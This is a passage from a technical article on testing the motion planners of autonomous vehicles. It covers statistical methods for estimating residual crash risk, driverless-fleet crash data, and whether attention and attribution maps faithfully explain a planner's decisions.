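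With more variables, engineers need help to find such clusters. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation among the failures, and then grouped the results. They found three groups of AST failures and rebuilt a typical sequence of sensor errors for each, which caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. But the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road.

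Hodge and colleagues instead grouped scenarios by the descriptions that the language model had written. One triggering condition that resulted was "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". Such descriptions also need testing. For a revised version of one scenario, the model wrote that it had cleared a corridor to improve reliability. Collisions in 50 runs fell from 144 to 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15.

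### Exploratory driving and shadow mode

Real traffic includes situations that no engineer has put into a simulator. Exploratory driving looks for them by sending the vehicle, supervised by a safety driver, on varied routes that might include a market street, a school at closing time or a new building site. The planner controls the vehicle, so the team sees the consequences of its actions. The method is slow. If pedestrians emerge beside parked vehicles once per 1,000 km, a car that covers 200 km a day will encounter this once every five days on average.

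Shadow mode collects data much faster. The planner runs in cars that people drive, receives live sensor data and computes trajectories, but does not control the cars. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50 km a day, covers 50,000 km and meets about 50 emerging pedestrians daily. If the planner braked too little once per 200,000 km, the accepted limit, the fleet would record such a failure about every four days.

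The cars cannot upload everything, so the developer has to define which moments to save. A large difference between the planned and driven trajectories can serve as a trigger, but it also captures many harmless differences in driving style. Hard braking by the driver when the planner would have continued is more informative. It can also reveal a pedestrian the perception system missed, because the driver reacts to someone who is not on the object list.

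Shadow mode has the weaknesses of open-loop testing. If the driver passes the van at 25 km/h, the recording doesn't show whether the planner would have arrived there at 40 km/h. As with disengagements, engineers rebuild the saved moments in simulation, but they give the planner control several seconds earlier. They use the results as starting points for further searches.

### When a search finds nothing

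Random testing that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Warner and colleagues saw no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so the probability of a collision per run was below about 0.15%, at 95% confidence, for that scenario and that model of sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing (AST) then caused collisions in 94.6% of its test runs with the same planner. Both figures can be correct because AST deliberately chose errors that would almost never occur at random.

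A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate. That rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing scenarios, and a search does not select scenarios according to their probability. Suppose the search at the van had become stuck at short distances and reported no avoidable collisions in 2,000 runs. If one emerging pedestrian in 100 walked backwards and the planner failed for all of them, it would fail in 1% of encounters, twice the accepted 0.5%. Running the same search for longer might still not find these failures.

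The exception is a search that records how likely it was to choose each scenario. If the developer also knows how likely that scenario is in real traffic, importance sampling can correct for the difference. Feng and colleagues designed their adversarial traffic to allow this correction.

Without those probabilities, the developer can still test how well the search finds flaws. One way is to run it on a planner with a deliberate flaw, such as a slow reaction to pedestrians between 14 and 16 m away, and count the runs it needs to find the flaw. If the search misses flaws that were put there deliberately, it provides very little evidence that a planner has no unknown ones.

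## Estimating the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and the developer has to show that it meets the acceptance criterion. An acceptable planner fails so rarely that most tests record no failures, so counting failures is not enough to measure this risk. The developer also needs to know which failure rates a test with no failures can rule out.

### How far to drive without a failure

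Suppose harmful events happen at an average rate of R per km, independently of one another. The number of events in τ km then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k events) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!, with λ = R · τ

The probability of seeing no events is therefore e^(−R·τ). The developer wants a test that a planner worse than the accepted rate A_H would pass with a probability of at most α. Among unacceptable planners, the one most likely to pass has a rate barely above A_H, so the test is long enough once e^(−A_H·τ) = α. Solving for the distance gives

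τ = −ln(α) / A_H

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. The car therefore has to drive about three times the minimum average distance between events that the criterion allows, without a single event.

With the often-quoted US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit, τ is about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make τ 272 to 214 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive 275 million miles. In their review, Betschinske and colleagues consider distances derived this way infeasible for highly automated vehicles.

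One event ends a zero-event test, so the developer may prefer a longer test that allows one. The condition becomes e^(−λ)·(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 4.74 and a distance of about 435 million miles. The extra distance gives a good planner a better chance of passing:

| Planner's true rate | Passes 275 million miles with no event | Passes 435 million miles with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit | 5% | 5% |
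| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 92% |

As with repeated runs in simulation, the developer must fix the test in advance. If the developer plans a test that allows no events, sees one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles, the chance that a planner at the limit passes rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out such extensions and require a new test after a failure.

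Repeated retraining has a similar effect. If a developer tests ten versions that are all just at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The 95% describes how reliably the test rejects bad planners. It is not the probability that a planner that passes is good, which also depends on how many bad ones the developer submitted.

The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give the level in its example as 67% and calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. That factor corresponds to 63%, where −ln(α) equals 1 and the car has to drive the accepted average distance only once. The notation can also cause errors. The standard and Putze's slides use α for the confidence, so their formula is −ln(1 − α)/R. Entering a confidence of 0.95 as α in −ln(α)/R gives a distance 58 times too short.

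### From 30 million kilometres to 736 trials

The van example has two limits, one for serious injuries (A_H) and one for braking too little (R_HB). A third way to run the test is to count encounters with emerging pedestrians instead of kilometres.

| What the test measures | Limit | Needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 1e-7 per km | 30 million km |
| Braking too little | 5e-6 per km | 600,000 km |
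| Braking too little, per encounter | 0.005 | 736 trials |

Twenty test cars that each drive 200 km a day would need about 20 years for the first test and 150 days for the second. The third takes about six hours on one simulator at 30 seconds a trial.

Moving from the first row to the second saves a factor of 50 only if one failure in 50 leads to a serious injury. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this conversion leaves out the uncertainty in its probabilities. The 95% confidence therefore applies only to the rate of braking too little, and the claim about injuries is less certain.

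The third row uses a method that Vaicenavicius and colleagues proposed and that ISO included in an annex to the standard. The planner can brake too little for an emerging pedestrian only when one emerges, so

E[HB] = P(HB | trigger) · E[trigger]

where E[HB] is the rate of hazardous behaviour per km and E[trigger] is the rate of encounters. Each factor needs its own evidence. The developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each, because the chance that at least one of them is wrong is then at most 5%.

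For the encounter rate, suppose that cars record 80 emerging pedestrians in 100,000 km. The measured rate is 8e-4 per km, and its upper bound at 97.5% confidence is just under 1e-3. With 1e-3 as the bound, the planner may fail in at most 5e-6 / 1e-3 = 0.005 of encounters. The earlier formula for repeated runs then gives the number of trials needed without a failure:

n ≥ ln(0.025) / ln(1 − 0.005) = 736

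The 598 runs calculated earlier for the same 0.5% treated the encounter rate as known and used the whole 5% for the trials.

The split lets the developer skip the driving between encounters, but it hardly reduces the number of encounters that the planner has to handle. At 1e-3 per km, 600,000 km of driving contains about 600 emerging pedestrians.

### What the trials have to represent

The trials have to be independent. If the tester runs 736 trials with the same street and van and only tiny variations, the planner may pass them all for the same reason, and the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other streets.

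The tester also has to draw encounters in the same proportions as they occur in traffic. In the earlier search example, the planner failed for every pedestrian who walked backwards, and these were one in 100 of the pedestrians who emerge. A set of 736 trials drawn this way would include at least one such pedestrian with a probability of 99.9%, and the planner would fail the test. If the simulator had no pedestrians who walk backwards, the planner would pass all 736 trials.

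Encounters sampled from traffic also include pedestrians who appear too close for any planner to stop in time. If more than one encounter in 200 were like this, the vehicle would exceed the limit however quickly it reacted, and the developer would have to lower the approach speed. The developer could restrict the trigger to pedestrians at least 12 m ahead, but injuries to closer pedestrians would still count toward the 1e-7 per km allowed.

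The hardest assumption to support is that the simulator is valid. If the real car would fail in one of every 200 trials that the simulator counts as a pass, those false passes alone would reach the 0.5%. Engineers would need about 600 track repeats to rule this out, far more than the 20 in the earlier example. The six hours of simulation therefore support the 0.5% only if the developer has other strong evidence that the simulator is valid, such as separate tests of its braking, sensor and pedestrian models.

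### Importance sampling

A tester who knows that pedestrians rarely walk backwards can simulate them more often and correct the result afterwards. This is importance sampling. The estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here f is 1 if the planner fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of the scenario in traffic, and q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it.

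In traffic, 1% of emerging pedestrians walk backwards, but the tester includes them in half of the runs. Each run with a backward walker therefore has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and every other run has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 runs contain a backward walker, and the planner fails in 200 of those and passes all the others. The estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.4%, with a standard error of about 6% of that value. Ordinary sampling would produce about four failures in 1,000 runs, with a standard error of about half the estimate.

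The improvement applies only to the cases the tester chose to emphasise. The 500 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% among ordinary pedestrians, which alone would exceed the limit. The method also needs a good estimate of p(x). If 2% of real pedestrians walked backwards instead of 1%, the correct result would be 0.8%.

Betschinske and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could also correct the results of road tests on routes chosen to be difficult, but they found no study that had done this. A route has so many characteristics that its probability in normal driving is hard to model, and if the planner often failed on a particular street, those failures may have happened there by chance.

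### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value analysis estimates the rate of failures from less serious events, which are more common. The analyst chooses a measure of how close each encounter came to a failure, keeps the values above a high threshold u, and fits a curve to them:

P(X > x) = P(X > u) · [1 + ξ·(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the data. If ξ is 0, the bracket becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

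For the van, the measure could be the required deceleration when braking begins, with failure above the available 6 m/s². Suppose 10% of encounters need more than 4 m/s², and σ is 0.5 m/s². The estimated failure probability depends on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.003% |
| 0 | 0.18% |
| 0.2 | 0.53% |

The limit is 0.5%, so the verdict changes within this range. Collecting a hundred values above the threshold would take about 1,000 encounters and would determine ξ only to within roughly ±0.2.

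Real applications have been more encouraging. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and co-workers applied the method to recorded human driving and estimated collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a zero-event test requires. But the results depended heavily on the measure they chose.

The method is particularly weak for learned planners because it assumes that serious failures are more extreme versions of mild ones. This assumption fits a planner that brakes slightly late for many pedestrians, but a planner that brakes perfectly for nearly everyone and does not brake for people who walk backwards may produce no near misses before its first collision.

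### Bayesian and sequential tests

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. With a flat prior, which favours no rate over another, the required distance is the same as in the zero-event formula. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near zero, which alone reduces the van's 600,000 km to about 384,000 km.

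The developer could instead base the prior on an earlier vehicle. If that evidence counted as 300,000 km without a failure, the new planner would need only another 300,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues object that there is no standard way to decide how much old evidence should count, and that small software changes can alter behaviour considerably, so they recommend the flat prior for now. This seems right for a learned planner, since developers must justify reusing old evidence even when they have only retrained the same planner.

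Sequential tests let the tester check the result after every kilometre. Abraham Wald's version compares two average distances between failures, the accepted one and a better one. For the van, take 200,000 km and 400,000 km, with a 5% chance of accepting a planner at the first and a 20% chance of rejecting one at the second. After k failures, the planner passes once it has driven

1,109,000 km + k · 277,000 km

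The tester rejects the planner if failures come too quickly, for instance if the third happens within the first 208,000 km. Even without a failure, this test takes almost twice as long as the zero-event test, but the tester no longer has to start again after a single failure.

The better distance must be above the limit. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a method that Almasri and colleagues proposed in 2024, which sets it below the limit. The test then checks whether the system is barely acceptable or worse. It needs less driving, but it no longer keeps the chance of passing an unacceptable system below the stated level.

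### Scenario types that nobody has seen

All these calculations take the possible scenarios as given or rely on driving to supply them. Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses recorded events to estimate how much is still missing:

probability that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose the test fleet records N = 2,000 unusual events and analysts sort them into types, N₁ = 40 of which occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next unusual event will be of a new type is N₁/N = 40 / 2,000 = 2%. This is because an event whose type occurs only once would still have been new if it had come last, and that is true of 40 of the 2,000 events.

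If unusual events happen once per 100 km, unseen types occur at 2e-4 per km, or 40 times the accepted rate of braking too little. To stay within that rate, the planner could fail in at most one in 40 events of unseen types, even if it never failed in a familiar situation. The estimate does not measure how the planner would actually perform in them. It also depends on how analysts define the types. If they merge "pedestrian pulling a trolley" and "pedestrian pushing a pram" into one type, N₁ falls although the fleet has collected no new data.

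Hauer and colleagues, also covered in the Darmstadt review, ask how likely a data set is to have missed a type of unusual event with a given frequency. If a type makes up 0.1% of unusual events, the probability that 2,000 independent unusual events include none of that type is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%.

Unseen failures matter most when surprises are heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the risk comes from a great many types that are each extremely rare. For example, two hypothetical planners both fail once per 100,000 km. The first has 10 types of failure, each occurring once per million km, while the second has 10,000 types, each occurring once per billion km. In a test of one million km, each planner fails about 10 times, and the developer then corrects every type of failure that appeared.

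The corrections remove about 63% of the first planner's risk but only 0.1% of the second's, because nearly all of the second planner's failure types have yet to appear. The two planners have the same failure count before correction, but Good–Turing estimation distinguishes them by the share of failures whose type was seen only once, which would be about 37% for the first planner and nearly 100% for the second. If a developer keeps finding new kinds of failure, correction will therefore probably reduce the risk slowly, and a general measure such as a lower speed in narrow streets may reduce it more.

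### Whether anything can replace test driving

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce the distance a road test requires. Their main example is automatic emergency braking that activates without reason. They judged each approach by whether its effect can be calculated, how much it threatens the validity of the result, what is still missing before anyone can use it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. The table gives the last three ratings.

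| Approach | Validity | Readiness | Works on a black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert accepted harm into accepted behaviour | Neutral to positive | Positive | Positive |
| Split hazardous behaviour by trigger | Neutral to positive | Neutral to positive | Negative to positive |
| Count on redundant parts | Neutral | Positive | Negative |
| Accept less confidence | Negative | Positive | Positive |
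| Sequential testing | Neutral | Positive | Positive |
| Bayesian statistics | Negative to positive | Negative to positive | Positive |
| Choose difficult routes | Negative | Negative | Neutral to positive |
| Extreme value analysis | Negative to positive | Neutral | Negative to positive |
| Replay recorded drives | Neutral | Negative | Negative |
| Scenario-based testing | Neutral | Neutral | Negative to positive |

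They describe the ratings as subjective, and the automotive supplier Continental funded the work. They conclude that none of the approaches can fully replace test driving. They found no accepted coverage threshold for scenario-based testing, the approach closest to what planner developers already do, and no general way to convert scenarios into equivalent kilometres.

The estimated risk of a redundant system can depend heavily on whether failures are assumed to be independent. Suppose the planner and a separate emergency brake each fail in 1% of encounters. If their failures are independent, both fail in only 0.01% of encounters. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as a camera that misses dark clothing, both fail in about 0.1%, ten times as often. A developer has to know the architecture well to tell which figure is closer to the true rate.

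Replaying recorded drives can show that new emergency-braking software would have braked unnecessarily, but replay has the weaknesses of any open-loop test when used to evaluate a planner. Even for emergency braking, the recordings may differ from what new sensors would have captured.

The review also quotes a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving, which suggests testing conditionally automated cars over about the same real-world distance as current driver assistance systems. That distance is practical to drive, but it supports a weaker claim about harm for an automated system, which has no attentive driver to correct its mistakes.

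### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis now cover more miles than any test fleet could. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
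|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's vehicles were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark. If the crash rate was constant, 7 crashes in 437 million km give an upper bound of about 3e-8 per km at 95% confidence. This bound covers injuries of any severity, yet it is below the van's hypothetical limit of 1e-7 per km for serious injuries alone. Data from a fleet of this size can therefore test such a limit directly, but only after people on public roads have been exposed to the risk.

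The total is close to the 275 million miles calculated above, but that calculation requires one unchanged system to drive the whole distance without a death. Most of Waymo's results pool many software releases, and the company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

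The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers using data from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a typical person to call the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure is based on about 555,000 miles. At the human rate for all four cities, only about two such crashes would be expected in that distance.

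The comparison required judgement, because companies have to report much smaller incidents than people do. IIHS classed only about 22% of the reported crashes as ones that a person would report. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other operators do not publish their driverless mileage. Insurance claims avoid the police-reporting problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, carried out by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. It gives reductions of 88% in property-damage claims and 92% in injury claims.

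*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, and the share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' own descriptions and agreed with the structured records in only 74% of the cases that could be scored. Jang's checks suggest that classification errors do not explain the single-vehicle result, but the evidence for the turning result is weaker.

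Empty cars also lower injury figures, because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data had no passengers when they crashed. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human-driven ones, and Jang attributes about 42% of this gap to empty vehicles. Waymo answers that its crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as its injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Pedestrian injuries don't depend on passengers either, so the objection is weaker for the reduction in pedestrian injuries, which is the most relevant one to the van.

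These results are strong evidence that a whole system crashes less than human drivers do in certain cities. The planner is one part of that system, along with sensors, perception, maps, route choice and remote human assistance. The system could have a low crash rate even if its planner brakes late, as long as an emergency brake often corrects it, and a planner from the same company could do worse with other sensors.

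Tests of a planner alone have the opposite limitation. *TeraSim* (2025) simulated the conventional planner of the open-source system Autoware, giving it the true positions of all road users. It crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. This rate excludes the effect of perception errors, but it depends on the simulated traffic and on how the planner was connected to it, so it cannot predict how often a car would crash on the road.

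Waymo says that pedestrians regularly appear from behind parked cars, but its crash figures do not include the number of such encounters or the vehicle's approach speed. With both, an outside analyst could estimate how often the vehicle drives too fast to stop, including the times when the pedestrian happened to wait.

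## What attention and attribution maps show about a planner

Crash rates and test results show how a planner behaves, but not what its decisions depend on. To check whether a planner relies on the wrong cue, a problem called causal confusion, developers often use maps that highlight parts of the camera image or the object list. An attention map shows the weights a transformer uses to combine information from its inputs. An attribution map shows how much each part of the input contributed to an output, as calculated from gradients or by altering the input.

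An attention map may highlight a parked van as the vehicle approaches it. An engineer can infer from this that the planner is responding cautiously to the van only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the trajectory.

### How a planning transformer computes attention

A transformer represents each input and each planned point as a token, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, the network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

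a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the length of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij·v_j, to token i.

A simplified one-layer planner shows what attention weights leave out. Each object's value is a single number, the change in planned speed it would cause if it had all the weight. The vehicle approaches the van at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and would keep that speed if there were no objects.

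| Object | Score (q·k/√d) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 3 | 84% | −0.03 m/s | −0.025 m/s |
| Oncoming car | 1 | 11% | +0.05 m/s | +0.006 m/s |
| Parked car opposite | 0 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

The van receives 84% of the planner's attention, and the planned speed is 11.08 m/s. If the tester removes the van, the other two weights rise to 73% and 27%, and the planned speed becomes 11.14 m/s, so the van has almost no effect on the plan. The vehicle passes the van at about 40 km/h, well above the 34 km/h limit, although the attention map looks like evidence of caution.

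Now suppose a pedestrian replaces the oncoming car, with the same score of 1 but a value of −40 m/s. The weights stay the same, so the map still highlights the van, but the planned speed drops to 6.5 m/s. The pedestrian, with 11% of the weight, causes nearly all of this change.

In this second scene, removing the van does change the plan. The pedestrian's attention weight rises from 11% to 73%, and the planner stops. The van added almost nothing to the sum but took weight away from the pedestrian. Multiplying each weight by its value improves on using the weights alone, but it still does not predict the effect of removing an object.

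### Mixing across layers and residual connections

Real planners have many layers, which makes the weights harder to interpret. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, so there are 64 weights for every pair of tokens. After the first layer, the van's token also contains information from other tokens. If 30% of its content came from the pedestrian, and a waypoint in the last layer gives the van 80% of its weight and the pedestrian 10%, then 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of what the waypoint receives came from the pedestrian through the van. That is more than twice the share that came directly from the pedestrian, but a map of the last layer would attribute that 24% to the van.

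Residual connections also make attention weights harder to interpret. Each layer adds an update to what the token already contains, and the weights show what the update consists of but not how large it is. If a waypoint token already encodes "continue at 40 km/h" and the last update is tiny, it hardly matters which objects that update came from.

Attention rollout is meant to correct for both effects. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix, to represent what the token keeps, and multiplies the results across layers. But it still leaves out the values, so it would not detect the harmless van in the example above.

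### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing debated whether attention weights explain a model's output before the question arose for driving. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, on tasks such as classifying reviews. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of removing it. Jain and Wallace could also replace the learned weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They concluded that a reader cannot treat the weights as the reason for the output.

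In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one input at a time, without changing the rest of the network that had learned them. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong. They tried training whole networks to use different weights and succeeded, but those weights worked less well than the original ones when a simpler model had to rely on them. On some tasks, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention explained little there.

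Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what "explanation" means. An engineer looking for possible causes of a failure can use an explanation even if it is only one of several possible explanations. But a safety claim such as "the vehicle braked because of the pedestrian" implies that the vehicle would not have braked if the pedestrian had been absent, so the evidence for it has to rule out other causes, such as the stripes of a crossing. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention does not rule out such causes, so a developer who accepts it still needs a separate test for the safety claim.

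### How often attention identifies the right object

Early results for driving were mixed. *Attention Is Not Relevance* cites 2017 work in which attention maps often highlighted parts of the image with no objects. Labelling the object with the most attention as relevant had more success with the original PlanT, but the test let a rule-based driver control the car using only that object. It therefore shows whether the object was relevant to the rule-based driver's decisions, which may not depend on the same objects as PlanT's.

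*Attention Is Not Relevance* instead compares attention with the effect of each object on PlanT 2.0 itself, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The reference is an intervention test: a program removes one object at a time and measures how the plan changes. The relevance of object o is

R_o = max(Δv_o / 2.0 m/s, ADE_o / 1.5 m)

where Δv_o is the change in planned speed and ADE_o is the average displacement of the planned path. An object is relevant if R_o is greater than 1.

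The two constants are noise limits. PlanT 2.0's output depends slightly on the order of the object list, and in 99% of cases shuffling the list changed the speed by at most 2.0 m/s and the path by at most 1.5 m. These limits are high for a safety analysis. An object that made the planner approach the van at 40 km/h instead of 34 km/h would count as irrelevant, because the difference is only 1.7 m/s. A planner whose speed can change by that much when the scene hasn't changed also has a weakness that should be listed separately in the SOTIF analysis.

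The study calculates three attention scores for each object from a single run of the network: the average weight in the last layer, the sum over all layers and heads, and attention rollout. It then ranks the objects by score and counts those above the first large drop as relevant. A threshold β sets how large the drop has to be. The last-layer average gave the worst results at every threshold. Rollout produced fewer false alarms than the sum but missed more relevant objects.

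The table gives the results for the sum, with misses at β = 1.1 and false alarms at β = 2.0. Each was lowest at that setting, so no single setting achieves both figures.

| Road layout | Relevant objects missed, one in the scene | Relevant objects missed, two in the scene | Flagged objects that were irrelevant, one flagged | Flagged objects that were irrelevant, two flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
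| Single lane, straight | 1.7% | No such scenes | 72.1% | 74.2% |
| Several lanes, straight | 9.5% | 51.4% | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Single lane, junction | 14.5% | 51.9% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Several lanes, junction | 14.7% | 52.4% | 49.1% | 52.7% |

Attention does well at finding the relevant object on a simple straight road, mainly because it tends to favour the vehicle directly ahead. The expert that PlanT 2.0 learned from sets its speed by the vehicle ahead, which may explain this tendency. But the vehicle ahead often has little effect on the plan, such as when it is moving at a similar speed, so about three in four flagged objects on straight roads were irrelevant. At one junction, attention highlighted a car ahead that was leaving and missed another that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

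The ranking rule may contribute as much as attention does to the miss rate of about 50% with two relevant objects. If four objects score 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, a threshold of 1.1 finds a drop after the first object and flags only that one, whereas a threshold of 2 flags the first two. A rule that always flags exactly one of two relevant objects misses 50%, which is close to the measured values. The rule is less likely to explain the false alarms, because even in scenes where all three scores found every relevant object, attention separated relevant objects from irrelevant ones far less clearly than the removal test did.

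The results are grouped by road layout rather than object type, so they give no separate miss rate for pedestrians. They also come from one planner in one simulator. That is enough to reject the assumption that a planner's attention identifies what affects its decisions, but another planner's attention could do so more reliably.

### A more favourable result for attention

*VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines features from a vision-language model and a model of three-dimensional geometry. It divides each of three camera images into 17 × 30 cells, 1,530 in total, and a small planner computes the trajectory from these cells.

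The planner's attention looks sensible. When the route turned left, the planner gave 37% of its attention to the front-left camera and 24% to the front-right one. When the route turned right, the front-right camera received more. Cells along the vehicle's path made up 2.2% of the grid but received 12.9% of the attention.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the trajectory depended on these cells. They replaced the contents of selected cells with the camera's average and measured how far the waypoints moved.

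| Cells replaced | Average shift of the waypoints |
|---|---|
| 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| Random 5% | 0.066 m |
| 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
| Cells along the path | 0.414 m |
| Random cells, same number as along the path | 0.043 m |

The most-attended cells mattered about eleven times as much as random ones. This does not contradict the findings for PlanT 2.0, because that study tested whether attention could pick out individual objects, which is harder. This test replaced about 77 cells at once, so it shows that the important information lies somewhere among them, but not which cell or road user made the difference.

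The architecture may also help. In PlanT 2.0, the object tokens exchange information with each other in all eight layers. VLG-Drive's planner reads the same stored cells in each of its three layers, so its attention weights are closer to a record of which cells it drew information from. But the two large models have already mixed information across the image before the planner reads the cells, so a cell at the edge of the van can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

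The sample is very small, at 12 scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose one scene with a low, one with a medium and one with a high trajectory error for each of four types of route command. The result gives developers a reason to repeat the test on more scenes, especially scenes with pedestrians.

### Attribution from gradients and from altered inputs

Attribution methods start from the output. A gradient-based method calculates how much the planned speed would change if any one pixel or number in the object list changed slightly. This takes one additional pass through the network, so it is fast.

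A gradient describes only small changes, however, and can be zero for the most important object in the scene. Suppose the strength p of the pedestrian's signal inside the network runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly visible), and the planned speed is

v = 9 · (1 − min(1, 2p)) m/s

When the pedestrian is clearly visible, the pedestrian signal p is 1 and the vehicle stops. Without the pedestrian, it would drive at 9 m/s. A slightly weaker signal would still make the vehicle stop, so the gradient is zero and the pedestrian appears dark on the map. Integrated gradients avoids this error by averaging the gradient over all values of p from 0 to 1, which attributes the full change of −9 m/s to the pedestrian. But the result depends on what the analyst chooses as the "absent" state, and for a camera image neither a black nor a grey picture is an obvious choice.

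A perturbation-based method covers parts of the input and measures how the trajectory changes. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it needs many more runs. It can also miss objects that have the same effect on the plan. If two pedestrians step out side by side, covering either one leaves the planner braking for the other, so both appear irrelevant. A grey patch in the middle of a street is also unlike anything in the training data, so if the plan changes, the cause may be the patch and not the missing pedestrian.

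### Sanity checks that a map can fail

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the map. The map should change, because the network can no longer do its task. For some popular gradient-based methods, including guided backpropagation, it hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image, which a program can do with no knowledge of the task.

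An attribution method that highlights edges would outline a pedestrian whether or not the planner's network used the pedestrian in its decision. Engineers reviewing the map would find it reassuring, even though the outline is not evidence that the network did so.

In a second check, the researchers trained a network on randomly assigned labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one. A planner developer could do the same by shuffling the recorded trajectories among the scenes. If the method still highlights pedestrians and traffic lights after this training, its maps are weak evidence of how the planner makes driving decisions. Passing both checks shows only that the map depends on the network and its training, so the map could still highlight the wrong object.

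Insertion and deletion scores test the ranking more directly. For insertion, a program starts with a fully covered image, uncovers the highest-ranked regions first, and records how quickly the original trajectory returns. For deletion, it covers the highest-ranked regions first and records how quickly the trajectory changes. Both scores use the same artificial patches as perturbation-based attribution methods, so they tend to favour those methods.

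### Predicting collisions from attribution maps

Some researchers use maps as a warning signal instead of an explanation. ThirdEye (Andrea Stocco and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropy of attention maps to warn of unreliable driving decisions. Entropy measures how evenly the attention is spread, and it is low when a few regions receive most of it. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that attention may not reflect the evidence a planner used. For example, the simplified planner above had the same attention weights, and therefore the same entropy, with the oncoming car as with the pedestrian, although it planned speeds of 11.1 and 6.5 m/s.

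Yang and colleagues use perturbation-based attribution instead. They tested three end-to-end planners (BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD) on the validation part of nuScenes, a data set of recorded drives with six cameras. Their program divides the six images into small regions and looks for a set S that scores well on two measures:

sufficiency = −‖trajectory with only S visible − original trajectory‖

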